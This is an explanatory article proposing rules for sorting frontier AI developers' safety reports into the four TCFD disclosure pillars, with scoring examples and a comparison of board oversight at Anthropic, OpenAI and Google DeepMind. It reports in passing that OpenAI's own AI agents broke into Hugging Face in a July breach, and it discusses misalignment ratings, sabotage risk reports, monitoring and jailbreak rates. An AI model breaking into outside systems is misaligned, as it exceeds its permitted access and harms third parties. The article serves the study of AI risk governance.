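# Sorting frontier AI developers' safety reports into the four TCFD pillars

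## The four TCFD pillars and the safety documents AI developers publish

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) was an international group from business and finance that recommended what companies should tell their investors about climate change. Its 2017 recommendations fall under four headings, usually called pillars in corporate reporting: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish documents about severe risks, including standing policies, test reports for new models and, in Anthropic's case, a periodic assessment of the whole company. None of the three arranges these documents under the TCFD's pillars. The question is how many of the items on the TCFD's list the documents include anyway.

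### What the Task Force asked companies to disclose

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, how the financial sector could take account of climate change. The FSB concluded that investors, lenders and insurers lacked the information to judge climate-related risk. It set up the Task Force in December 2015 with 32 members and Michael R. Bloomberg as chairman, according to the FSB's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017), the notice that accompanied the final report. The members came from banks, insurers, pension funds, large industrial companies, accounting firms and rating agencies. They released a draft in December 2016 and received over 300 responses. IAS Plus's *TCFD published final recommendations on climate-related financial disclosures* (2017)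 gives 29 June 2017 as the publication date of the final version.

The recommendations were voluntary. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, the sister body of the board that writes international accounting rules, issued a climate disclosure standard, IFRS S2, organised around the same four pillars. The Task Force disbanded later that year. Some countries have since written IFRS S2 into law, making the four-pillar structure mandatory there. Altiorem, an online library of sustainable finance, accordingly lists the TCFD as part of IFRS in its entry for the 2017 document, *Final report*.

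The TCFD's final report, which has the same title as the FSB notice (2017), lists eleven recommended disclosures under the four pillars. They are usually cited by pillar and letter. Words in quotation marks in the table are the TCFD's.

| Item | What the company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Governance (a) | "the board's oversight of climate-related risks and opportunities" |
| Governance (b) | "management's role in assessing and managing climate-related risks and opportunities" |
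| Strategy (a) | which climate risks and opportunities the company has found "over the short, medium, and long term" |
| Strategy (b) | how those risks and opportunities affect its "businesses, strategy, and financial planning" |
| Strategy (c) | "the resilience of the organization's strategy" under several climate scenarios, "including a 2°C or lower scenario" |
| Risk management (a) | its "processes for identifying and assessing climate-related risks" |
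| Risk management (b) | its "processes for managing climate-related risks" |
| Risk management (c) | how all these processes "are integrated into the organization's overall risk management" |
| Metrics and targets (a) | the metrics with which it judges climate risks and opportunities, "in line with its strategy and risk management process" |
| Metrics and targets (b) | its greenhouse gas emissions in "Scope 1, Scope 2, and, if appropriate, Scope 3", with the risks they bring |
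| Metrics and targets (c) | "the targets used by the organization" for climate risks and opportunities, and its "performance against targets" |

Nine of the eleven recommended disclosures would make sense for almost any large risk if "climate-related" were replaced with another adjective. The exceptions are Strategy (c), which refers to a specific temperature, and Metrics and targets (b), which covers greenhouse gas emissions from the company itself (Scope 1), from the energy it buys (Scope 2), and from the rest of its supply chain and the use of its products (Scope 3). Six of the eleven cover opportunities as well as risks, so a document that covers only hazards can at most partly answer them.

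The TCFD wanted companies to include these disclosures in their annual financial filings, where it expected the chief financial officer and the audit committee to review them. Disclosures on governance and risk management always belonged there, but those on strategy and on metrics and targets did only if they were financially material, meaning that they mattered to investors' decisions. If national filing rules conflicted with this, a company could use another official report that was published at least once a year, available to investors and subject to much the same internal checks as the accounts. Within the TCFD's scheme, this alternative is probably the closest thing to an AI developer's safety report.

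### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks. It applies across the company's frontier models, and the company revises it when it chooses rather than on a fixed schedule. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares such policies across the industry. The elements it lists include conditions for halting development, timetables for testing, oversight arrangements and procedures for updating the policy itself. Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as a voluntary framework when it announced version 3.0 in February, though laws in California and the EU now require some documents of this general kind.

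Much of a framework depends on its capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, in each area of risk that the company tracks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can discover new flaws in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them. It needs suitable tools and access to do so, but no human direction along the way.

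The other developers use their own terms. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains (Google DeepMind, 2025, post on version 3.0, as later updated).

Developers also change their thresholds. One of Anthropic's concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and version 3.0 of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. In May it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) lists both changes on its policy page. Someone who compares two statements that a model falls below a threshold therefore has to check whether the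 threshold changed between them.

### System cards and Google's two-part version

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card reports the tests the developer ran on the model and the safeguards around it. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the term. A card normally covers one model, or sometimes two closely related ones, so the number of cards a developer publishes in a year depends on how many models it releases.

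Google uses the term "model card" for a shorter document. Google DeepMind explains on its website that its model cards summarise its safety reports, which contain the full results and mitigation plans. For Gemini 4 Argon, a frontier model that Google introduced in autumn 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi counted 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report (*Gemini 4 Argon*). Google also published a blog post for general readers, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

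The long document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), includes an assessment of the model against the company's framework as one chapter. For an earlier model, the company published this kind of assessment separately, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The Argon chapter covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The report also describes the model's training, the filters applied during use, and the programme that gives trusted users wider access.

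Length is a poor guide to how much a reader learns, though. thezvi welcomed the 217 pages but still found them frustrating. He often had no way to interpret the scores, and Google switched between earlier models when making comparisons with Argon, in a way he thought ensured Argon came out ahead.

### Risk Reports and residual risk

Anthropic's Risk Report is the closest of these documents to what the TCFD had in mind. It assesses catastrophic risk across the company's models, whether or not a release is near. Anthropic introduced the format with version 3.0 of its policy and published the first two *Risk Reports* in February and August 2026.

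The August edition assesses both Mythos 5 and what Anthropic calls "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic has no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A system card would not have covered it, because system cards are published when a model is released.

Residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, also features prominently in Risk Reports. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company identifies a risk, assesses it before safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and then decides whether it is acceptable.

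In its August report, for example, Anthropic assesses misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It argues first about how likely harmful misalignment is in its models, then about how far monitoring, sandboxes and other controls would limit the damage, and then gives an overall rating. Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. The ratings show which way the risk has moved, but not by how much.

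Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has published similar assessments of single models. In February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for AI research was increasingly hard and had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The first covered Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview followed in April.

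Anthropic's policy also provides for outside review of Risk Reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one section of the August edition for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal text of the report, and the company could redact or veto their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Their review is a useful check on the report's argument, but they could not examine the underlying evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, made the related point after the February rewrite that the new documents add transparency but still rest largely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

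### Roadmaps, legal frameworks and other company documents

The February rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of company-wide safety goals that Anthropic says it will grade itself against. Anthropic updates the list as goals change and moves finished or heavily revised ones to an archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One archived goal, on finding ways around the company's own safeguards, had a target date of 1 January 2027; Anthropic marked it complete in October 2026. GovAI hoped other developers would copy both the Roadmap and the Risk Report.

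In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework has chapters on incident response, security, model reporting, outside experts and internal responsibilities. According to a secondary account, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses the framework at least once a year and, for its most capable models, considers at least every six months whether to update its reports under EU rules.

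Anthropic has a separate compliance framework beside its main policy. It also published a *Public Benefit Report* (2026) on progress towards its charter, and intends to publish one every year. The report's five "pillars" are Anthropic's own and are unrelated to the TCFD's four.

Anthropic has filed an S-1, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Companies submit this registration document to the US securities regulator before they sell shares to the public. Its readers are investors, the audience the TCFD wrote for, so it is closer than any system card to where the Task Force preferred disclosures to appear. But it is a securities filing, so a disclosure in it is not part of the company's safety reporting.

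### The documents and their dates

These were the main documents at the start of December 2026. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards appear as a series because each new release adds another.

| Developer | Document | Covers | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Company | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Safety Roadmap | Company | Changed 19 October 2026 |
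| Anthropic | Risk Report, second edition | Company | 14 August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment Risk Update, Claude Mythos Preview | One model | 7 April 2026 |
| Anthropic | System cards | Usually one model | With releases |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Company | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Company | 28 May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Path to Astra | One model | 1 September 2026 |
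| OpenAI | System cards | Usually one model | With releases |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Company | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report | One model | October 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon model card | One model | Autumn 2026 |

No third Risk Report from Anthropic had been found by then. The list includes a periodic, company-wide account of risk only for Anthropic. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, readers have to piece together the company's position from its policy on what it intends to do and its reports on what it found about particular models.

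OpenAI's policy is also the oldest of the three by a year. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In the July breach, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two weeks after the announcement OpenAI was still judging Astra by the thresholds of April 2025, and no rewritten text had surfaced by early December. On 18 November OpenAI published a long post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes new practices, such as a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release, and frontier training with no live internet access. OpenAI's most recent account of what it does is therefore a blog post, some nineteen months newer than the policy it works under.

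## Rules for sorting a safety document into the four pillars

Two people who sort the same safety documents into the TCFD's pillars will probably get different results unless they follow the same written rules. The procedure has five steps. The person who carries them out is called a coder, as is usual in social science.

1. Fix the list of documents and a cut-off date.
2. Split each document into passages that make one claim each.
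3. Assign each passage to one of the eleven recommended disclosures, or to a remainder if it fits none of them.
4. Give every disclosure a coverage score from 0 to 3 for each developer.
5. Have a second coder repeat the work without seeing the first coder's results.

Step 3 poses an immediate problem because the TCFD asked about risks to a company, while AI developers' safety reports are mostly about risks a company poses to everyone else.

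### Risk to the company and risk from the company

The TCFD divided climate risks to a company into physical risks, such as a flood that damages a factory, and transition risks, such as a carbon price, a lawsuit or a change in what customers want. The FSB and its Task Force had investors, lenders and insurers in mind as readers, because they bear the financial consequences of their own decisions. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon is worried about different people, most of whom have no money in the company.

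Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit that brings together companies, civil society groups and academics, defines two kinds of materiality used in corporate reporting. Information has financial materiality if it matters to investors, which is the test the TCFD used. It has impact materiality if it matters to readers such as governments, academics and civil society groups, who want to know how the company affects people, society or the environment. IFRS S2 uses financial materiality, the Global Reporting Initiative uses impact materiality, and the EU's sustainability standards use both.

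The choice between the impact reading and the financial reading makes a large difference to the result. Suppose a developer reports that a new model gives beginners real help with a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it added. On the impact reading, the report provides information about how the company assesses and manages risk. On the financial reading, it provides very little relevant information unless the developer adds what the finding could mean for its revenue, legal liability or ability to raise money. A warning that a safety incident might drive customers away is useful to an investor but gives the public almost no information about the danger.

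Governance would score about the same whether or not the pillars are read in financial terms, since a board committee that oversees catastrophic risk counts either way. Strategy and metrics would score much lower on the financial reading. The main finding would then be the undisputed point that safety reports are not financial reports. According to Partnership on AI, investors often use system cards, but the main readers are regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers.

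The financial reading has another weakness, which matters more for catastrophic risk. A company cannot lose more than it has, so its shareholders would lose the same amount in a disaster that bankrupts it as in one a hundred times worse for everyone else.

The coder therefore reads materiality mainly as impact materiality and notes beside each passage whether it is financially material too. The drawback is that a developer with high scores may still not have given investors the information the TCFD wanted them to have.

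### The eleven questions

The table translates each recommended disclosure into a question about catastrophic AI risk. The last column shows what an investor would ask instead.

| Item | Main question (impact materiality) | Noted beside it (financial materiality) |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (a) | How does the board, or another body above management, oversee catastrophic risks from the company's models? | Does it also oversee what those risks could cost the company? |
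| Governance (b) | Which managers assess and handle these risks, and who decides whether to train, use or release a model? | Which managers answer for the cost? |
| Strategy (a) | Which catastrophic risks does the company see in the short, medium and long term? | Which of them threaten the business, and when? |
| Strategy (b) | How have these risks changed what the company builds, releases and spends money on? | How do they affect revenue, costs and access to capital? |
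| Strategy (c) | Would the company's plan for limiting catastrophic risk hold up in several different futures, including a severe one? | Would the business hold up? |
| Risk management (a) | How does the company find and assess catastrophic risks? | How does it assess its exposure to lawsuits, new laws and lost trust? |
| Risk management (b) | What does it do to keep these risks down, and when would it stop? | How does it limit its losses, for example through insurance or contracts? |
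| Risk management (c) | How do these processes connect with the way the company manages its other risks? | Do they feed into its financial planning? |
| Metrics and targets (a) | What does the company measure to judge catastrophic risk? | What does it measure to judge the financial effects? |
| Metrics and targets (b) | What are its results on a common set of measurements, covering models it uses internally, models it has released and what others build on them? | What losses could follow from those results? |
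| Metrics and targets (c) | What targets has it set for catastrophic risk, and how is it doing against them? | Which financial targets depend on them? |

The translation leaves out opportunities, which six of the original TCFD items cover alongside risks. A developer could fairly cite benefits, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, but safety documents are mainly about hazards. Marking them down on six items for the same omission would hide the differences between them. A document therefore gets a full score on an item if it fully covers the part about risks.

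Strategy (c) also no longer names a specific scenario. The TCFD could ask for "a 2°C or lower scenario" because governments had already agreed on a temperature goal in Paris. There is no agreed equivalent for AI, so the question only requires that one of the scenarios be severe.

### Finding an equivalent for greenhouse gas emissions

Metrics (b) is the hardest item to translate. Companies convert their emissions of different gases into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so they can add them up and compare totals with other companies. The TCFD also had a financial reason to want this figure. According to the FSB document, climate risks would probably affect companies largely through limits on emissions, along with effects on energy and water, so heavy emitters could lose more.

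The Task Force later pushed harder for this number than for most others. In 2021 it updated its guidance to ask companies for Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions whether or not they judged them material, and strongly encouraged them to disclose Scope 3, according to the *TCFD technical note* from CDP, a nonprofit that runs a worldwide environmental disclosure system. The update did not change the eleven items.

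Developers have no common unit for adding a 2 percent chance of helping a cyberattack to a 1 percent chance of helping a poisoner. Simple substitutes also work poorly. The computing power used in training indicates a model's size, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A count of past incidents leaves out disasters that have not happened yet, which are the ones safety frameworks mainly address.

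The nearest equivalent is a common set of tests that different developers run in the same way and report side by side. The tests should follow the idea behind the three scopes, that a company is responsible for more than what happens on its own premises. They would cover models that staff and automated agents use inside the company, models the company has released, and the products and agents that other people build on them. The first group roughly resembles Scope 1, and the last roughly resembles Scope 3. Scope 2, the emissions from energy a company buys, has no good counterpart.

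Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) give examples of such a measurement in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. A developer could require that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) succeed, or that the model refuse more than 99 percent of harmful requests. They found no such measurable requirement for safeguards against misuse in any of the twelve frameworks they read. Jailbreak rates from different developers would be comparable only if the attackers had used the same methods and tried equally hard. A developer's private test therefore counts under Metrics (a), however precise it is, and only a shared test counts under Metrics (b). The coder also records which of the three groups of models the shared test covers.

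### From documents to scores

These rules apply to the documents listed in the previous section, and the cut-off date is 1 December 2026. A standing policy of any age counts if it was still in force on that date. A report on a company's past actions counts as recent only if it covers the twelve months before the cut-off date, since the TCFD expected companies to report every year.

Other assessors set similar cut-off dates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, uses evidence collected up to 3 June. With a cut-off, a score can go out of date almost at once. SaferAI's researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but Anthropic then replaced it with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026 according to GovAI.

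The coder next splits each document into passages. A passage is the shortest stretch of text that makes one claim, which may be half a sentence or a whole table. A sentence with two claims that belong under different items becomes two passages. A claim that appears in several places counts once.

The coverage score has four levels. The invented examples in this table all concern pausing the training of a model.

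| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | The documents contain nothing about pausing |
| 1 | Stated in general terms | The company would consider a pause if risks became too high |
| 2 | Specific about who, what or how | A named officer can order a pause if a model crosses a given threshold |
| 3 | Specific, and reports what the company did or found in the period | The officer paused training for two weeks in March, for a stated reason |

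A developer's score on each item is the score of its best passage for that item, so ten vague passages about oversight still score 1. The coder records which passage decided the score so that anyone who disagrees can check it.

Some passages could go in more than one place. These rules settle most of the cases:

- **Promises and reports.** A promise scores at most 2, however detailed it is. A company reaches 3 only by reporting something it did or found.
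- **Thresholds and numbers.** A capability threshold belongs under Risk management (a), because the company uses it to assess a risk. What the company will do when a model crosses the threshold belongs under Risk management (b). If the threshold has a numerical test, the number goes under Metrics (a).
- **Ratings.** A verbal conclusion such as "low risk" stays with the assessment that produced it, under Risk management (a).
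- **Thresholds and targets.** A target is a result the company wants to reach by a certain date. A threshold is a level it watches for, and may hope never to reach, so it does not count as a target.
- **Last resort.** A passage that still fits two items equally well goes to the one that comes first in the TCFD's list. This is arbitrary, but two coders can apply it the same way.

Some content fits none of the eleven questions. System cards include scores on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding tests, that nobody has connected to a severe risk. Some cards discuss model welfare, or whether the models themselves have interests that deserve protection. Findings by outside reviewers don't fit naturally under any of the questions either.

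For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic arranged an outside review, which belongs under risk management. But it would be odd to give Anthropic credit for METR's criticism, particularly as it concerns something Anthropic left out.

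Passages that fit none of the four pillars go into the remainder, and the coder reports how many there are. If half of a document ends up in the remainder, the four pillars describe it badly, whatever its scores are. Reporting the count also stops coders from dropping difficult passages unnoticed.

### Two passages from the documents

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for AI that improves itself. Stelling and colleagues quote this threshold as a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", sustained for several months.

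The coder splits OpenAI's description of its self-improvement threshold into two passages. The first, that OpenAI uses the threshold to judge self-improvement, goes under Risk management (a). It scores 2 because OpenAI specifies what would count but doesn't report anything that happened. The second, the figure of one-fifth, goes under Metrics (a). It also scores 2, because OpenAI gives the measure but no measured value. It would score 3 if OpenAI also published its current rate of progress on that measure.

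None of this passage goes under Metrics (c), because it describes something OpenAI watches for. It also lacks financial materiality as it stands. OpenAI's scores on these two items are provisional, since a system card may contain a better passage.

The other passage, from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, covers the misalignment rating, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Under the rule on ratings, it goes under Risk management (a) because Anthropic gives no numerical test that separates "very low" from "low". Movement along a scale does not make the rating a metric. The passage scores 3 because it is specific and reports what the company found in the period. The financial note is again blank because the rating concerns harm to others and the passage has nothing about what the change might cost Anthropic.

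So the passage with "low" scores higher than the one with "one-fifth", even though it is much less exact, because Anthropic gets credit for reporting a result. A reader who cares more about precision could reasonably object.

### Measuring agreement between two coders

The second coder shows whether the rules work for anyone other than the person who wrote them. Counting how often the two coders agree is a start, but it overstates how reliable their sorting is. If most passages in a document concern risk management, two people who sorted it carelessly would still agree quite often.

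Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement the coders reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance, given how often each of them used each category:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort 20 passages from a system card into only three categories, to keep the example small.

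| | Coder B: risk management | Coder B: metrics and targets | Coder B: anything else | Coder A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: risk management | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Coder A: metrics and targets | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Coder A: anything else | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Coder B's total | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

The coders agree on 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 of the 20 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. For chance agreement, multiply the two coders' shares in each category and add the results:

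(10/20 × 10/20) + (6/20 × 7/20) + (4/20 × 3/20) = 0.25 + 0.105 + 0.03 = 0.385

Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385), or about 0.67. The coders achieved roughly two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. People often call anything between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", but the cut-offs are only a convention, and 20 passages is a small sample. If coder B had moved just one of the eight passages that both coders had assigned to risk management to metrics, kappa would have dropped to 0.60.

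The table of disagreements is usually more useful than the single figure. Three of the four disagreements here are between risk management and metrics, so these coders should revisit the rule on thresholds and numbers. For the 0-to-3 scores, weighted kappa is better because it treats a disagreement between 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 0 and 3. Neither version measures whether the rules are sensible, because two coders can agree perfectly while following a bad rule.

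SaferAI instead had one researcher score three parts of the assessment and another score the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until little disagreement was left. This probably catches many mistakes, but reviewers who can see an earlier score may be influenced by it. Independent coding avoids that but requires doing the work twice. Scores from only one coder are provisional until someone else tests them.

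### Partnership on AI's draft

Partnership on AI has already adapted the four-part structure to AI. Its July 2026 draft keeps governance, strategy, and metrics and targets as headings, widens risk management to "Impact, Risk, and Opportunity Management", and replaces the eleven items with ten.

The two governance items are close to the TCFD's. Under strategy, the draft combines the company's risks and opportunities and their effects on the business in one item. It adds an item on how the company's AI strategy affects people, society and the environment, and another on the views of stakeholders such as workers, users and affected communities. It has no item on resilience. One of the ten items covers how a company tracks whether its risk management works. None corresponds to greenhouse gas emissions.

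Giving impacts their own item handles the problem of materiality more neatly than choosing one reading of the term, because a company can then describe harm to the public in one place and harm to its finances in another. Partnership on AI leaves the definition of materiality to whichever reporting standard the company already follows.

The draft applies to companies that buy AI as well as those that build it, and would suit a bank or hospital group that uses AI at least as well as it suits Anthropic. It covers job quality, privacy, discrimination and water use, but does not treat catastrophic risk separately. It has no scoring scale because Partnership on AI wrote it to help companies decide what to publish. Partnership on AI also warns in the draft that many of AI's effects are not suited to numerical measurement, which may be why the draft includes no common figure for companies to report.

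The TCFD's original eleven recommended disclosures are a better basis for this mapping than Partnership on AI's list. With them, a reader can see the gaps in an AI developer's reporting, including the gap on resilience, and compare that reporting with an oil company's. Partnership on AI's list would be the better starting point for a company that has no existing disclosures to sort.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

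The SaferAI study is the closest existing work to a scored mapping. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they took from earlier work on adapting risk management to AI from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. They scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

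| Developer | Overall | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

These are low marks, but the researchers meant the standard to be demanding. They calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from companies not adopting what others have already written down. However, some of those provisions may be easy to write but hard to keep. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that the researchers place at the frontier, and such a company may never have to act on its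 promises.

SaferAI's four dimensions do not match the TCFD's four pillars. Identification, analysis and treatment would all fall mostly under the TCFD's risk management pillar. No dimension covers strategy, and numerical indicators appear within analysis and treatment rather than in a dimension of their own. A company could get full marks from SaferAI without saying how its plans would fare in a different future.

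SaferAI also read only the frameworks. It left out system cards because they record what a company did for one model, vary widely in detail, and could favour companies that publish more. These are good reasons, but leaving out system cards would make this mapping pointless, since a score of 3 depends on evidence of what a company did.

The choice of evidence can change how the companies rank. SaferAI scores Meta at 21 percent and Google DeepMind at 20, partly because Google DeepMind's framework has more wording like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute looks at a wider range of evidence and ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Its summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, with Meta fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). SaferAI's gap of one percentage point should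 not count for much, because one person's judgement can move a single criterion from 25 to 50 percent.

### Long documents and silent ones

Including system cards brings back the bias toward long documents that SaferAI avoided. Because the best passage sets the score, a developer gains nothing by repeating itself, but a long document still has more chances to include a passage specific enough to score well. Google's 217-page report on Gemini 4 Argon therefore has an advantage over a blog post because of its length alone.

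Detail can mislead in the same way. Amazon scored highest in SaferAI's study for protecting its models from theft, at 74 percent, with nearly three pages on security that even named encryption standards. The researchers note that they assessed whether a framework describes a process and could not tell whether the process is any good. A company can define a threshold clearly but set it too high to catch anything. The coverage score has the same limit. A 3 means the company reported something specific, and what it reported may be alarming.

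The opposite mistake is to treat missing disclosure as proof that a company does nothing. Developers have reasons to keep some practices private, especially in security, where a full description would help an attacker. A company with careful habits and thin documents will score worse than it deserves. A company can also promise more in its documents than it does in practice. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A score of 0 therefore means "no disclosure found in these documents by this date", and a developer can overturn it by pointing to the page the coder missed.

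## What the documents say about governance

Governance (a) covers the board's oversight, and Governance (b) covers management's role. The decision to release a new frontier model publicly involves both, so it is a convenient example to trace through each company's framework.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out its policy, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company, and its board has a Safety and Security Committee. Google DeepMind's framework does not name the equivalent bodies.

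| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the risk assessment? | Internal subject-matter experts | Not named | Not named |
| Who approves? | The CEO and the RSO | The CEO or the CEO's delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who in the company hears about it? | The board and the Trust, after approval | The Safety and Security Committee, which has "visibility into processes" | Not named |
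| Who else can stop it? | The board and the Trust, if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | The board, which can reverse a decision | Not named |

### Anthropic's board usually hears afterwards

The Anthropic column describes how the company approves a Risk Report. After experts write a draft, colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The CEO and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Anthropic promises that the two will promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. Including the feedback is useful because it lets directors read staff objections.

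Anthropic's board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report when the company relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that its model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose the same risk. The stricter rule is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", so the judgement probably falls to the two executives who want to proceed.

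Risk Reports come out every three to six months, regardless of when Anthropic releases models. A model released between reports still needs the RSO's approval, and if it is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of its risks. But the duty to notify the board applies only to Risk Reports, so the policy doesn't rule out directors first learning of a flagship model months after its launch, though that would be surprising.

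After the February rewrite, GovAI suggested that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Version 3.4 still does not require this. The board has firmer control over the policy itself, because the CEO and the RSO can only propose changes, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust.

The RSO has a lot of power under this arrangement. The same person approves deployments, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out and decides what its unclear passages mean.

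### OpenAI's advisers recommend and its leadership decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires two reports before the release of a model that reaches a capability threshold. One contains the results of capability tests, and the other describes the safeguards and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

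The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so they depend on the people they advise for their seats. It also chooses the chair, who settles any final decisions the group needs to make.

The Preparedness Framework gives the board broader formal power to stop a release than the other two frameworks do. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework doesn't require the leadership to tell the committee about a release beforehand, and it sets no timetable for reports.

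Two months before it published the framework, OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments that the committee oversaw major releases and could delay them until safety concerns were resolved. The framework doesn't mention the power to delay, though the committee may still have it.

There is also some doubt about which board is meant. The Preparedness Framework refers only to OpenAI's board of directors, but by May 2026 OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework described the committee as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The May document doesn't resolve this, because it refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a deployment. The May document also says that the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides the models in the EU, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes.

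OpenAI's most recent description of its review process is looser than its Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group reviews every deployment within the framework's scope. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The looser wording may not mean weaker oversight, because the post also applies to decisions during research, many of which the older framework did not cover.

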